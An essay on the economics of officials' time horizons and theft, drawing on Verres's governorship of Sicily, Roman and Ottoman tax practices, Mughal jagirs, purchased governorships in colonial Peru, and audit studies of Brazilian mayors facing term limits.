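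A little arithmetic shows how weak most of these penalties were. Suppose a jury will convict a governor with probability *p* and make him repay *m* times what he took. Each coin he steals then brings him, on average,

1 − *pm*.

Under the lex Calpurnia, a convicted governor repaid only what he had stolen (*m* = 1), so theft paid unless conviction was certain. With double repayment, it paid if the probability of conviction, *p*, was below 0.5, and with two and a half times repayment, if *p* was below 0.4. The first court convicted one in five of the men who faced a charge. At that rate, a governor would keep on average half of what he stole, even under the heaviest of these fines. Banishment was a serious additional penalty, but it was the same for stealing 1 million sesterces as for 40 million, so it gave a governor who had already stolen enough to risk it no reason to stop.

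### Three years in Sicily

Gaius Verres governed Sicily from 73 to 71 BC, according to Famous Trials' *Cicero Accuses Verres*. He had stolen in earlier posts too. As a praetor in Rome, he found fault with a contractor's repairs to a building whose columns were very slightly off vertical, and demanded a bribe. He refused an offer of 200,000 sesterces, gave the job to an accomplice for 560,000 and made the first contractor pay for it.

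By Cicero's account, Verres sold verdicts in Sicily, stripped temples of their statues and ruined the farmers. Sicilian farmers owed Rome a tenth of their harvest, and Cicero says that for three years Rome received its tenth and Verres took everything else. That is a prosecutor's exaggeration, but Cicero also gave figures. The district of Agyrium had 250 farmers in Verres's first year and 80 in his third, according to official records that the town's envoys had read to the court. At Herbita the number fell from 252 to 120. Together the two districts lost 60 per cent of their farmers in about two years. Cicero claimed that much the same had happened in all the areas that paid the tithe, though he presumably picked examples that helped his case.

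Olson expected this damage from a thief who does not care about next year's harvest. The theft of the statues also fits his account, because they were easy to carry away.

Verres governed for three years instead of the usual one, and the longer term did not restrain him. Whether that counts against Olson depends on how long Verres expected to stay. His intended replacement, Quintus Arrius, never arrived, apparently because Rome needed him in the war against Spartacus's slave army, so Verres may have begun each year thinking it would be his last. Even if he had expected to stay all three years, that is well under the nine-year break-even point for seizing a mill.

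Cicero put Verres's thefts at 40 million sesterces, but before the trial he had asked for 100 million. Cowles attributes the difference to the law, which allowed a claim of two and a half times the amount stolen, though some readers have accused Cicero of inflating the claim and then retreating. The true figure could have been much higher. The German historian Adolf Holm noticed that Cicero's charges over just one kind of grain purchase came to more than 100 million, and Cowles thinks Cicero limited the formal charge to what he could easily prove.

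The short terms of Rome's own officials made it harder to bring Verres to trial. Cicero obtained 110 days to collect evidence in Sicily. Verres's advocate, Quintus Hortensius, then arranged for someone to bring a case against another governor and ask for 108 days, which put that case ahead in the queue and used up most of May, June and July. The praetor in charge of the court, Manius Acilius Glabrio, was honest, but a friend of Verres would replace him on 1 January. Eight of the perhaps 26 jurors would also leave at about the same time to take up new posts. Public games were due to interrupt business for some forty days, so Verres had a good chance of delaying the trial until the court was more favorable to him.

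Cicero opened the prosecution of Verres on 5 August 70 BC by calling his witnesses at once instead of giving the expected long speech. After nine days of testimony the case was hopeless for the defence, and Verres went into exile at Massilia, now Marseille, before the verdict. The court ordered him to pay an indemnity, but the amount is uncertain. If it was 3 million sesterces, as one tradition holds, he repaid 7.5 per cent of what Cicero said he had stolen. He lived in Massilia for 27 years with what remained of his art collection.

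Nearly everything known about Verres's governorship comes from Cicero, who prosecuted him. Cicero never delivered most of the speeches, but wrote them up as though for a second hearing that Verres's flight had made unnecessary. Cowles finds their arguments often illogical and aimed at prejudice, though he also calls the speeches the chief source for the state of the provinces in those years.

### The price of a jury

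In the speech he delivered from *In C. Verrem* (translated by C. D. Yonge, 1903), Cicero says that many witnesses had heard Verres explain how he divided the profits of his three years in Sicily. The profits of one year were for himself, those of the second were for his patrons and defenders, and those of the third, "the most productive and gainful of all", were for the jurors.

Cicero may have embellished the story that Verres set aside a year's profits to bribe his jurors, but the sums are not absurd. A year's profits, a third of 40 million sesterces, came to about 13.3 million. A friend of Verres reportedly said that he had bought jurors for 300,000, 400,000 and 500,000 each. Paying all 26 jurors the highest price would have cost 13 million, and buying the 14 votes needed for a majority at the average price would have cost only 5.6 million.

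Cicero used the boast to argue to the jurors that foreign nations would soon send ambassadors asking Rome to repeal its extortion law and abolish the trials. He said a governor who faced no trial would take only what he thought enough for himself and his children, but the trials made him take enough for his patrons, his advocates, the praetor and the jury as well. For example, a governor who wants 10 million for himself and expects to spend 20 million on avoiding conviction would take 30 million, so the law meant to protect the province would triple its losses.

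The argument that bribing jurors led governors to extort more assumes that governors would otherwise have stopped before taking everything they could. A governor already taking that much would have to pay the bribes out of his own share. The form of the bribe also matters. A fixed fee makes a governor poorer, which gives him more reason to extort, whereas a percentage of the loot would work like a tax on theft and might discourage it. The prices Verres's friend mentioned look more like fixed fees.

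Famous Trials prints another of Verres's favourite sayings from earlier in the same speech, that the people who needed to worry were those who had stolen "only as much as is enough for themselves". This follows from the fixed cost of bribing a jury. A governor who has stolen 2 million sesterces cannot pay a jury 5.6 million, but one who has stolen 40 million easily can. Such a court deters small thefts and encourages governors to steal more.

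Cicero's prediction about the ambassadors is much less convincing. Crowds of Sicilian envoys came to Rome to ask for Verres's trial, and many gave evidence although his successor in Sicily threatened witnesses and arrested some of them. Syracuse and Messana were the only important cities that stayed out, and Cowles says that both had shared to some extent in the proceeds. Cicero was also speaking to a jury of senators whose control of the courts was under threat, and he wanted to shame them into convicting. He also could not see the governors who stole less because they feared a trial, since such men rarely came to court.

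Even so, the boast suggests that one common remedy for short horizons, the threat of a trial after leaving office, can make an official plan beyond his term without making him behave better. Verres planned for his trial by collecting the money to bribe the court.

### Why Rome kept the terms short

In 46 BC, as dictator, Caesar limited former praetors to one year in a province and former consuls to two, even though the obvious remedy, if short terms made governors steal, was to lengthen them. The historian Cassius Dio explains that Caesar knew how much his own long governorship of Gaul had increased his ambition and power. He had used the army he commanded there to seize control of the state, and he did not want anyone else to do the same.

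Caesar's limit, like Andrew Jackson's belief in rotation, reflected distrust of long tenure, but it applied to men who commanded soldiers rather than to office clerks. Short terms protected the government in Rome from its governors, whatever their effect on the provincials. This also makes provinces harder to compare, because a ruler worried about rebellion will give the shortest terms to the men he trusts least, and perhaps in the richest places, where there is most to steal.

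A one-year governor did not have to plunder, however. Cicero governed Cilicia, in what is now southern Turkey, from the summer of 51 BC to the summer of 50 BC, as Wilkinson (1959) describes in a thesis on his governorship. In his letters he begged friends to make sure that nobody extended his term. He boasted of refusing money that earlier governors had accepted, including a large yearly payment from the people of Cyprus to avoid having soldiers quartered on them. He still came away with 2.2 million sesterces, which he insisted was legal. These claims come from Cicero himself, so they deserve some suspicion. He had little reason to expect another year in office, but he had good reasons to care about his reputation in Rome, including his earlier prosecution of Verres.

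Several features of the republican system would have led governors to steal even if their terms had been longer. Governors arrived in debt, they could not face trial until they left, and for much of the period their judges were senators who had governed provinces or hoped to. These conditions applied equally to governors who stayed one year and those who stayed three. Because nearly every governor faced them and also had a brief term, the Republic offers almost no way to tell how much of the theft was due to the short term, which would require a comparison with governors who stayed much longer.

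### Tiberius and the flies

The emperor Tiberius, who ruled from AD 14 to 37, left governors in place for years. The Jewish historian Josephus, writing later in the first century, gives a reason through a fable. A passer-by took pity on a wounded man whose sores were covered in flies and offered to drive them off, but the man asked him to leave them alone. These flies had drunk their fill and no longer bothered him much, he said, and if they went, a hungry new swarm would take their place and kill him.

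In *The Antiquities of the Jews*, Josephus then has Tiberius apply this to governors. Tiberius says they all have a natural desire for gain, and new ones have an "additional incitement" because they expect to lose the post suddenly. Olson made the same argument some nineteen centuries later.

The fable and the remark describe different causes. In the fable, the flies stop biting because they are full, which depends on how long a governor has already served. The governors in the remark hurry because they expect to leave, so their behavior depends on how long they have left. A new governor guaranteed ten years in office would want as much as any other new governor, but he would have no reason to hurry.

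Suppose, as in the fable of the flies, that each governor stops stealing once he has enough, say 10 million sesterces. Then 22 governors serving a year each will cost a province 220 million, while two governors over the same 22 years will cost it 20 million. The indebted governors pose the same problem, except that debt rather than appetite determines how much they steal. Cicero's complaint about the trials also assumes that a governor has a point at which he has had enough.

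Verres is poor evidence that governors took less the longer they stayed. If they did, his third year in Sicily should have been his leanest, but he called it his richest. By then he had learned how to extract more from the grain tithe, he may have known he was leaving, and he still had a jury to bribe. Any of these could explain it.

### What Tiberius was thinking

Tiberius may never have reasoned this way. Josephus tells the story to show how slow the emperor was about everything, and adds as further proof that he sent only two governors to Judea in 22 years, Valerius Gratus and Pontius Pilate. The historian Tacitus, writing about eighty years after Tiberius died, had heard several explanations for the long appointments, none of which involved sparing the provinces. Some said Tiberius disliked fresh trouble and let his decisions stand, and others that he was jealous and did not want many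 men to enjoy high office. Still others thought he could not make up his mind, because he feared that excellent governors would threaten him and bad ones would disgrace the state.

*Administration*, a survey of Tiberius's government on a website about Roman history, cites Dio's report that former praetors served three years under Tiberius and former consuls six. It also mentions governors of Spain and Syria whom he appointed and then kept in Rome, for reasons nobody has explained. A governor who never reaches his province cannot steal much there, although his deputies can. If Tiberius's policy had been to let governors take until they were satisfied, he would have sent these men to their provinces.

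A better-attested remark shows that Tiberius did understand why a ruler should limit taxation. Suetonius says that when governors recommended heavier taxes, the emperor replied that a good shepherd shears his flock and does not skin it. In Dio's version, he was rebuking the prefect of Egypt for sending him more revenue than expected. The prefect was overtaxing the Egyptians for the emperor's benefit, not his own, and Tiberius, who expected to go on collecting from Egypt for years, told him to stop. His reasoning resembles that of Olson's rancher, who guards his cattle. But Tiberius had to collect taxes through officials who did not share his long-term interest in the provinces.

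Longer appointments did not end abuse. *Administration* notes an unusually large number of extortion trials under Tiberius, several of which even Tacitus, who disliked him, thought well founded. The number might reflect more theft or an emperor who took complaints seriously. Gaul rebelled in AD 21 over taxes and debt. The Frisii, a people on the North Sea coast who paid their tax in ox hides, rebelled some years later, after the centurion in charge bankrupted them by demanding much larger hides than they could supply. Cappadocia, in what is now central Turkey, resisted Roman taxation in AD 36.

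The fable should fit Pilate best, since he governed Judea for about ten years. His contemporary Philo of Alexandria accused him of taking bribes, committing robbery and executing people without trial. Philo was quoting a letter in which a Jewish king contrasted Pilate with a better emperor's officials, so the list may be partly rhetorical. Josephus says that Pilate spent Temple funds on an aqueduct for Jerusalem, which caused a riot but was not theft for private gain. Pilate lost his post over the killing of a number of Samaritans. Augustus had sent three governors to Judea in about nine years, and Josephus reports no extortion by them. These five governors, three of them obscure, are too few to settle the question, but they give the fable no support.

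### Counting the charges

In the early Empire, governors serving at the same time had different terms. The proconsuls of Asia and Africa, whom the Senate chose by lot, normally served one year, while the emperor's legates in provinces such as Syria stayed until he recalled them. If short terms encouraged theft, the proconsuls should have stolen more each year than the legates.

The evidence for such a comparison would have to come largely from accusations, which Brunt (1961) discusses in *Charges of provincial maladministration under the early principate*. In one well-documented case, during Trajan's reign, the people of Africa prosecuted their proconsul, Marius Priscus, for extortion. *Africa under Trajan* recounts the three-day hearing before the Senate, where Trajan presided and Pliny the Younger spoke for five hours for the Africans, who won.

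Counting extortion trials would make short terms look worse than they were, because a governor could stand trial only after he left office. Even if every governor stole at the same rate, a province with annual governors could prosecute up to eleven of them in eleven years, while Judea could prosecute only Gratus, who governed it for that long.

Legates and proconsuls differed in more than tenure. The emperor chose his legates and could recall them at any time, so they had his favour to lose, but he could also protect them from accusers. Proconsuls received their provinces by lot and faced judgement by fellow senators. If the records did show more extortion among proconsuls, the one-year term would be only one possible reason.

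## Ottoman tax farms, Mughal revenue grants and purchased offices in Peru

In 1695 the Ottoman treasury began selling the right to collect taxes for the buyer's lifetime instead of for a few years. This came closer than Rome ever did to lengthening tenure while leaving everything else unchanged. According to Pamuk (2004), in *Institutional Change and the Longevity of the Ottoman Empire, 1500–1800*, one reason was that the state hoped collectors who stayed would take better care of the peasants and raise production over the long run. That reasoning is similar to Olson's.

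### From a three-year farm to a farm for life

Until the late sixteenth century, cavalrymen living in the countryside collected most Ottoman agricultural taxes, largely in kind, and spent them on equipping soldiers. New military technology then forced the empire to keep larger permanent armies, which needed cash, so the treasury turned to tax farming. A tax farmer bids at auction for the right to collect a tax, pays the state a fixed sum and keeps whatever he collects above it. The short Ottoman version, *iltizam*, lasted one to three years. The tax farmer paid part of the price in advance and the rest in instalments, and officials regularly checked his accounts.

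A tax farmer with a one-year contract gains from every extra sack he collects that year, and if a family abandons its plot, the next contract holder bears the loss. Many Ottoman tax farmers could not count on keeping their contracts for the full term. According to *Fiscal Crisis and Institutional Change in the Ottoman Empire and France* (Balla and Johnson 2009), the sultan could take a farm away whenever somebody offered more for it. Of 206 contracts between 1535 and 1620, the government revoked one in ten within a year. In 1618 the salt works at Salonica passed through four partnerships in twelve months.

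Balla and Johnson also compared each contract's stated length with its actual length. Each extra year in the contract was associated with only about 0.27 more years in possession, so a farmer who signed for three years instead of one could expect to stay about six months longer. Some contracts probably ended early because the partners fell out, but a farmer deciding how hard to press a village would have had to allow for that too.

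During the seventeenth century the Ottoman government lengthened its tax-farming contracts to five years or more, especially in wartime, and demanded a growing share of the price in advance. Pamuk points out that this made tax farming a way of borrowing, with future taxes as the security. Under the *malikane*, the life-term tax farm introduced in 1695, the holder made a large payment on entry and then annual payments until he died. In the early years the treasury auctioned 150 to 300 of these leases annually. Pamuk thinks the system's real use was to let the state borrow for longer, whatever officials said about the peasants.

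### What happened to revenue

Historians differ on how life-term tax farms affected the treasury. Ursinus (2012), in *The Transformation of the Ottoman Fiscal Regime*, says that the central budget was in deficit nearly every year of the seventeenth century and that life-term farms apparently helped to balance it afterwards, as long as the empire avoided major wars. Pamuk says that they reduced state revenue, because the government could not recover the farms when their holders died.

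Both can be right, since the treasury gets the entry payment at the start and loses revenue later. Suppose a district brings the treasury 80 coins a year on short leases, and a life-term buyer offers 250 coins at once and 40 a year after that. The treasury is ahead for the first six years. If the buyer lives for fifteen years, the treasury receives 850 coins instead of 1,200. It can then sell the farm again for another 250, but if his son keeps it without a new entry payment, the treasury goes on receiving 40 a year.

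Neither outcome shows whether peasants were better off. Treasury revenue could fall because the holders were gentler, or because they were just as harsh and kept more of the proceeds. Other conditions were also changing around 1695. The empire was at war with the Habsburgs until 1699, the sultan raised taxes, and the new leases covered new taxes as well as old ones. Pamuk dates a period of economic recovery and expansion from the start of the eighteenth century to the 1770s. A village that was more prosperous in 1730 than in 1690 may have benefited from peace rather than the new leases.

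### Holders for life and the men they sublet to

A life-term holder could sublet his farm. Pamuk describes many bidders as backed by partnerships of financiers and agents, who often intended from the start to divide a large contract into smaller ones. In the eighteenth century, between 1,000 and 2,000 people in Istanbul and another 5,000 to 10,000 in the provinces controlled most of the state's revenue. Many of the people who had a stake in a district's future were therefore far from the peasants who paid its taxes.

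Suppose a careful collector can get 30 coins from a village every year, while a harsh one can get 45 this year but only 20 in each later year, because some families leave. A collector with a one-year sublease earns more by being harsh. The life-term holder of the tax farm should prefer a careful collector, since careful collection yields 90 coins over three years and harsh collection 85, and the gap widens every year after that. But if he auctions one-year subleases from Istanbul, the man who plans to be harshest can make the highest bid. The holder benefits from his long tenure only if he can tell careful collectors from harsh ones, or if he grants subleases long enough to give collectors the same reason for restraint.

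Balla and Johnson say that the men who subleased the Ottoman life-term tax farms introduced in 1695 were often the same people who had bought short farms before then, but that they now stayed longer. The reform therefore probably lengthened the horizons of some collectors as well as those of the holders, though by less than a life term would suggest.

Subletting was also a problem under the older system, which had supposedly kept the collector close to the land. Ursinus cites the district around Manastır, now Bitola in North Macedonia, where the cavalrymen with tax rights mostly lived in town and often leased out the collection.

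### How long "for life" lasted

The sultan did not always respect the lifetime contracts. In 1714 he took back the farms in most provinces, and in 1717 he reinstated them at prices nearly 50 per cent above the original bids. Holders passed farms on to their children instead of returning them, and some stopped sending money to Istanbul. Balla and Johnson think they did this in response to the sultan's breaches. The government responded with more confiscations. In 1793, after failing to obtain a foreign loan, Selim III revoked the life grants and sold the farms on short terms again, although life grants later returned in a restricted form.

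After 1717, a holder had reason to fear losing his tax farm early but also some hope of keeping it in the family, so his contract was a poor guide to how long he expected to hold it. Holders who expected to pass their farms to their sons had the longest time horizons, but they also cost the treasury the most, so the state had a motive to seize their farms in particular.

A six-year French tax lease could support a longer horizon than an Ottoman grant for life. The French crown broke the leases on 26 of the 68 largest tax farms between 1598 and 1655, but after 1661 Louis XIV's minister Colbert helped to combine the farms into a single company, the Company of General Farms. The company pooled enough money to punish the king by refusing him loans, and its financiers lost the farms just once between 1681 and 1789. Balla and Johnson attribute the rise in what the company paid for its leases to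 this security. They do not claim that the French system was more efficient, and the higher payments would be consistent with heavier pressure on taxpayers as well as with better management.

Even for a holder with no fear of confiscation, most of the value of a lifetime right would have lain in its early years. After the war with Russia of 1768 to 1774, the government began selling shares, called *esham*, in the fixed yearly income from a tax source. Pamuk says that buyers paid six to seven times the annual payment for a lifetime share. A price of six and a half times implies that buyers discounted future income at about 15 per cent a year, for impatience and risk together. At that rate, a coin a year for three years is worth about 2.3 coins today, so a lifetime share was worth not quite three times as much as a three-year one.

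### The Mughal jagir

The Mughal emperors, who ruled most of India in the seventeenth century, paid their nobles and officers largely by assigning them the land tax of a particular area. The holder of such an assignment, called a *jagir*, did not own the land, and the emperor usually moved him to a different area within three or four years to stop him from building a local following. Caesar shortened Roman governorships for a similar reason, to prevent anyone else from rising to power as he had.

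François Bernier, a French physician who lived in India for most of the 1660s, thought these transfers were ruining the country. In a letter to Colbert, the minister who reorganised the French tax farms, he wrote that holders saw no reason to spend money on land that the emperor could take from them at any moment. They preferred to take as much as they could from the peasants, even if the peasants starved or fled. Bernier believed that the emperor owned all the land in India, and he wanted to show Colbert what happens to a country without private property. Many later historians reject his claim about royal ownership. This also makes his account of the holders' motives less reliable, because he presented those motives as a result of royal ownership.

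In 1963 the historian Irfan Habib built a theory of the Mughal Empire's decline partly on Bernier's complaint. He argued that the emperor wanted a tax peasants could keep paying, because he expected his dynasty to continue, while a grant holder who would soon be gone had no such interest. The tax already took most of what peasants could spare, so further pressure drove families off the land or into revolt, often under the *zamindars*, local landholders with hereditary claims on part of the produce. Habib argued that these revolts brought down the empire.

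His argument is a version of Olson's, except that after a few years a Mughal noble did not leave office but moved to another jagir, which another noble had just finished squeezing. As with Olson's roving bandits, each man's restraint benefited only his successor, and would have done so even if every noble expected a career of forty years.

Bernier also reported that peasants sometimes fled to the lands of rajas, hereditary chiefs whom the emperor did not move around, because they were less oppressed there. This comparison is the most useful in the debate because both kinds of ruler lived under the same empire at the same time. But rajas differed from jagir holders in more than length of tenure. They usually had ties of kinship and custom with the people they taxed, and they needed them as soldiers.

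The historians who dispute Habib question whether the countryside was exhausted at all. Muzaffar Alam, writing in the 1980s, found signs of growth in Awadh and the Punjab in the early eighteenth century, and thought prosperity had made the rebellious zamindars strong enough to resist. On this view the empire lost control of its provinces, but not because short-term holders had stripped them. The disagreement is partly regional, since evidence of growth in Awadh does not show what happened around Delhi and Agra.

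Pamuk describes the Ottomans, the Mughals and the Safavids of Iran passing through much the same stages, with prosperity in the sixteenth century and severe fiscal and military trouble in the seventeenth. Because all three empires shared these difficulties, a Mughal rule about transfers is not a good explanation for them, although it may have made them worse in India.

Imperial officers also limited what a holder could lawfully demand, and local record-keepers, whose posts were often hereditary, knew what each village had paid before. A strict emperor could therefore have made frequent transfers fairly harmless. Habib's theory depends on both frequent transfers and a failure of this supervision.

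### Buying a province in Peru

From the 1670s until 1751, the Spanish crown, short of money for its European wars, sold provincial governorships in Peru to private buyers, sometimes decades before the post fell vacant. The governor, or *corregidor*, served for five years, judging lawsuits and collecting taxes. His most notorious source of profit was the *repartimiento*, in which he forced Indigenous people to buy goods from him at inflated prices.

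Jenny Guardado of Georgetown University used the sale prices to measure what buyers expected to gain. *Office-Selling, Corruption, and Long-Term Development in Peru* (2018) draws on Spanish colonial archives, and the records cover sales in 49 of Peru's 51 provinces from 1673 to 1752, according to its *Online Appendix* (2018). Because a province might cost more for its climate or prestige, Guardado looked at how prices changed when Spain went to war, which left the crown desperate for money and less particular about its buyers. If buyers wanted office for extraction, wartime prices should have risen more in provinces where the repartimiento was most profitable.

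Prices in those provinces were on average 16 per cent higher than in the others, a difference worth more than three years of an army captain's pay. Buyers there also tended to have lower social status, particularly in wartime, and Guardado argues that such men had less reputation to lose at court. She considers whether war made Peruvian provinces more attractive, or whether the crown chose when to sell, and finds that neither explains the pattern.

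The provinces where wartime office prices exceeded peacetime ones by the most have lower household consumption, fewer years of schooling and worse public services today. They were already worse off economically in 1827, soon after Peru became independent. They also had more spontaneous uprisings while offices were being sold than between 1752 and 1780.

### A short term or a price to recover

All this is good evidence that people bought governorships to extract. It is not evidence that the five-year term made them extract faster, because the term was the same in rich and poor provinces and in war and peace. Guardado's comparison relies instead on variation in the crown's choice of buyers. In *Corruption and the Value of Public Office*, a working paper, Guardado (2018) says that a governorship promised "a quick fortune" despite its short term, but a longer posting might have promised a larger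 fortune.

The need to recover the purchase price is a separate motive from short tenure, and a smaller one than it appears. In the *Introduction* to her book on office-selling, Guardado (2025) gives an average price across the empire of around 4,000 pesos, or 44 years' wages for an Indigenous labourer. Historians put a governor's gains at 60,000 to 150,000 pesos. If those gains cover a five-year term, he recovered the price in four months at the lower estimate and in about seven weeks at the higher. Recovering it could not have been his reason for extracting during the remaining four and a half years or more.

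The price of a governorship in Peru probably depended on the length of the term, unlike a Roman candidate's election debts. A buyer would presumably have offered less for two years than for five, so a shorter term would have reduced the sum he had to recover. And, as with the bribes to Roman juries, the price could not have made a governor take more if he already took as much as he safely could.

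Borrowed money may still have mattered. Merchants supplied governors with goods and credit for the repartimiento, and a governor who had to repay a merchant before going home had a deadline.

Guardado identifies other ways that buying an office changed governors' behavior. Buyers could choose posts that suited them, so a man with merchant connections could bid for a port where he could profit from smuggling. They might also feel that the crown had sold them permission to profit, a concern raised by the king's advisers on the Indies. And the crown was reluctant to dismiss a buyer even when it knew of his misconduct, because it would have had to refund his money. By Olson's reasoning, this greater security during a five-year term should have made a governor a little more patient, but it also made dismissal less of a threat.

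Ending the sales in 1751 might have shown which of these motives mattered, but buyers who had paid in advance kept taking up their posts for years, some into the 1770s. In that decade the bishop of Arequipa complained to the king about the same abuses that two Spanish officials had reported thirty years earlier. The repartimiento was legal by then, so honest appointees had less reason to avoid it.

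The working paper does have strong evidence that the review after a governor's term affected the price of the office. A judge reviewed each governor after he left and sent the verdict to the *audiencia*, the region's council and high court, for confirmation. The crown also sold seats on these councils, and 122 of the 313 new members between 1687 and 1751 had paid for theirs. Guardado compared prices for the same governorship before and after a council's membership changed, using changes that followed a member's death because nobody chose their timing. A 10 per cent rise in the share of career officials from Spain on the council went with governorship prices about 18 per cent lower. Buyers evidently paid more when they expected a lax review, even though it was five years away.

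### Whose horizon matters

These three governments all set by rule how long a right lasted, but the holder was not the only person who decided how hard to press the taxpayer. A holder's long horizon does little for a village if the tax collector has a short one. The *esham* holders are the extreme case, because they bought a lifetime income but had no say in how tax farmers collected it.

The time horizon of the ruler who sells the right also matters. Although a dynasty should have the longest view of anyone, the Spanish crown sold provincial offices most carelessly in wartime, when it needed money at once. Guardado adds that this cost the crown little because the local treasury and population paid to put down the rebellions that followed. The Ottoman treasury accepted decades of lower income in exchange for entry payments during a war. Both governments acted like the autocrat in Olson's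 example who must get through the next year, and both left the cost to people who would be there longer.

It also matters who can end the appointment. Ursinus quotes an agreement from the district of Manastır in which the Christian householders of the village of Belacrkva appeared before the local judge and dismissed the notable who advanced their taxes. They appointed another, Rüstem Bey, on a contract they could revoke, and promised him a thousand piastres a year. He was one of the most powerful landowners in the district, so the villagers may have had less choice than the document implies. But his fee was fixed, and on paper he held the post only as long as the taxpayers wanted him to. A collector whom taxpayers can dismiss has insecure tenure but also a reason not to treat them harshly.

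## Elected officials in their last permitted term

Voters can remove a mayor at the next election, much as the householders of Belacrkva could dismiss a tax collector who pressed them too hard. Voters lose that power when the law bars the mayor from running again. Economists have therefore compared mayors who may run again with mayors in the same country who may not, to measure how much the hope of re-election restrains theft.

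Suppose a mayor can steal an extra 40 this term. If he does, his chance of winning another term falls by 30 percentage points, and another term is worth 200 to him. His expected loss is

0.3 × 200 = 60,

which is more than 40, so he leaves the money alone. In his final term he has no election to lose. The expected loss is zero and he takes the 40.

Elections do not restrain every official who can run again. A first-term mayor who can steal 70 will take it. A mayor who can steal only 40 will also take it if he is so far ahead or behind that the theft lowers his chances of reelection by just 10 points, which costs him 20. The 200 he expects from another term includes whatever he expects to steal during it, so a dishonest mayor may behave well now to keep a post he means to exploit later (the golden goose effect).

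Ferraz and Finan (2011), in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, use a model in which some mayors are honest and others are corrupt. A corrupt mayor comes across a random opportunity to steal an amount *r* in each term, and voters replace a mayor who has served them badly. In his first term he therefore holds back if

*r* < δ(μ + *E*),

where δ is his discount factor, μ is the average opportunity he can expect next term and *E* is the value he puts on holding office for its own sake. In his second term he takes whatever turns up.

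Suppose half of all candidates are honest, opportunities are equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100, δ is 0.9 and *E* is 20. A corrupt first-term mayor passes up any opportunity below 63, and the average theft across all first-term mayors, including honest ones, is 15. Voters remove those who stole, so only 39 per cent of second-term mayors are corrupt, but these steal every time and the average rises to 19. If *E* is 0 instead, the cut-off falls to 45. More corrupt mayors then steal in their first term and lose office, so the first-term average is 20 and the second-term average is 15.5. Second-term mayors now steal less on average than first-term mayors, even though the corrupt ones among them still steal every time. The last term can therefore create a strong incentive to steal even when average theft differs little or not at all between terms.

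### Brazil's audit lottery

A 1997 constitutional amendment allowed Brazilian mayors to serve two terms in a row, and they first ran for re-election in 2000. They can return after sitting out a term, but only 12 per cent of the mayors who were in their second term between 2001 and 2004 won the office again in 2008, so a second term is usually the last.

In May 2003 Brazil's federal government began choosing municipalities by lottery and auditing how they had spent federal money. Officials held the draws alongside the national lottery and invited journalists and political parties to watch. Ten to fifteen auditors then spent about a week in each town, checking accounts, inspecting building works and listening to residents' complaints. Their reports went to prosecutors, the federal audit court and the town council. The lottery made it hard for the government to single out its opponents, but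 it did not randomize which mayors were in their first or second term, because voters had decided that.

Ferraz and Finan read the reports from the first eleven lotteries and had complete data for 476 towns. They counted three things as corruption: rigged procurement, diverted funds and inflated invoices. The town of Itapetinga, for example, had $110,000 to spend on school lunches. It posted each call for bids an hour before the deadline, and the only firm that ever replied in time belonged to the mayor's brother. They counted lapses that voters would hardly notice, such as badly stored medicine or too few bidders for a job that the contractor did finish, separately as mismanagement. Their main measure of corruption is the money involved as a share of all the money audited.

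Auditors found some corruption in 79 per cent of the towns. The corruption involved 5.5 per cent of the audited money under the 270 first-term mayors and 7.4 per cent under the 206 second-term mayors. Ferraz and Finan report this gap of 1.9 percentage points as 27 per cent less theft among mayors who could run again, which is their well-known estimate. After they adjusted for differences between mayors, towns, states and audit rounds, the gap widened to 2.7 points, more than a third of the second-term level and worth about 150,000 reais in an average town.

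Nearly all of the gap was in procurement, where the figures were 3.3 per cent for first-term mayors and 5.0 per cent for second-term mayors. Diversion of funds hardly differed, at 2.1 and 2.2 per cent. This weakens an explanation based purely on incentives, because rigging a tender usually takes a cooperative firm, and a second-term mayor has had four more years to find one.

### Experience or incentive

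A second-term mayor has won twice, so he may be better than the average first-term mayor at both politics and stealing. Ferraz and Finan first compared second-term mayors with those first-term mayors who went on to win in 2004, and the gap grew to 4.0 points. But by then voters had learned of some audit results and punished the worst offenders, which made the winners unusually clean. Ferraz and Finan therefore used towns without a published audit to predict which first-term mayors would have won if no audit had been published. The gap between second-term mayors and this group was 3.4 points, though the prediction was right only 64 per cent of the time.

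To account for experience, they compared second-term mayors with first-term mayors who had held the office some years earlier, and found a gap of 3.8 points. Because contacts from an earlier term may no longer be useful, they also tried a wider comparison group that included first-term mayors who had recently been town councillors. The gap was again 2.7 points, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out zero. This comparison is also imperfect because councillors have far less power than mayors.

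A further test used the 328 towns where the sitting mayor ran in 2000, comparing towns where he barely won with towns where he barely lost. These two groups should be much alike, but second-term mayors still stole more, by 2.8 to 4.7 points depending on the curve fitted to the vote margin. The test cannot separate incentive from experience, because a mayor who barely won is both more experienced and barred from running again.

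Mismanagement was no more common under second-term mayors than under first-term mayors. Ferraz and Finan take this as evidence against the idea that mayors learn to be corrupt on the job, since they would expect an experienced mayor to commit more violations of every kind. I find this unconvincing, because learning to rig a tender gives a mayor no reason to store medicine badly.

Federal grants for public works are better evidence. Mayors have to seek these grants, and a new clinic or road helps them win votes. In their first year, first-term mayors were 5.8 percentage points less likely than second-term mayors to obtain one, as expected given their inexperience. By the election year, they were 14 points more likely, which experience alone can't explain. This reversal suggests that a coming election changes how hard mayors work, which makes it more plausible that it also changes how much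 they steal.

The gap was 9.8 points in towns with no local radio station or newspaper and 1.4 points in towns with one. Ferraz and Finan explain that a corrupt mayor who expects exposure has little chance of re-election to protect, so he steals at once and voters remove him. Informed voters are also a greater threat to a corrupt mayor, which could produce the opposite result, and Ferraz and Finan note that their prediction reverses if voters learn what a mayor has done rather than what sort of person he is. Because the theory can fit either result, this one is weak evidence for it, and the 9.8-point figure is based on only about 80 towns.

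### The gap over four mayoral terms

Dahis, Mattsson and Sales (2025), in *Reelection Incentives and Corruption*, extended the comparison to all 2,197 audit reports from 2003 to 2015, about 185,000 pages. They used GPT-4, a large language model made by OpenAI, to answer questions about how much money had gone missing, in what way and in how many cases. For each question, software split the report into short passages and gave GPT-4 the two that matched best.

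The method makes mistakes that a person would not. In the report on Peritiba, the program read an audited total of 1.27 million reais in a table as 1.27 reais. Dahis and colleagues checked suspicious values by hand, including 913 reports in which the program had found no corrupt money. After these checks, 512 reports showed no corrupt money. Their figures for the share of money involved correlate with earlier hand-coded ones at 0.44 to 0.47, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The hand-coded figures correlate with one another at only 0.48 to 0.71, so people also disagree about what counts as corruption.

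Over the whole period, reports on first-term mayors were 4.7 percentage points less likely to contain any corruption, against an average of 77 per cent. First-term mayors also had fewer corrupt cases and a smaller share of corrupt money (by about 6 per cent of the average), but these differences could easily be chance. When Dahis and colleagues reran the close-election test on the original 2003–04 data with a newer method that relies on towns nearer a tie, the gap was 2.2 percentage points and no longer distinguishable from zero.

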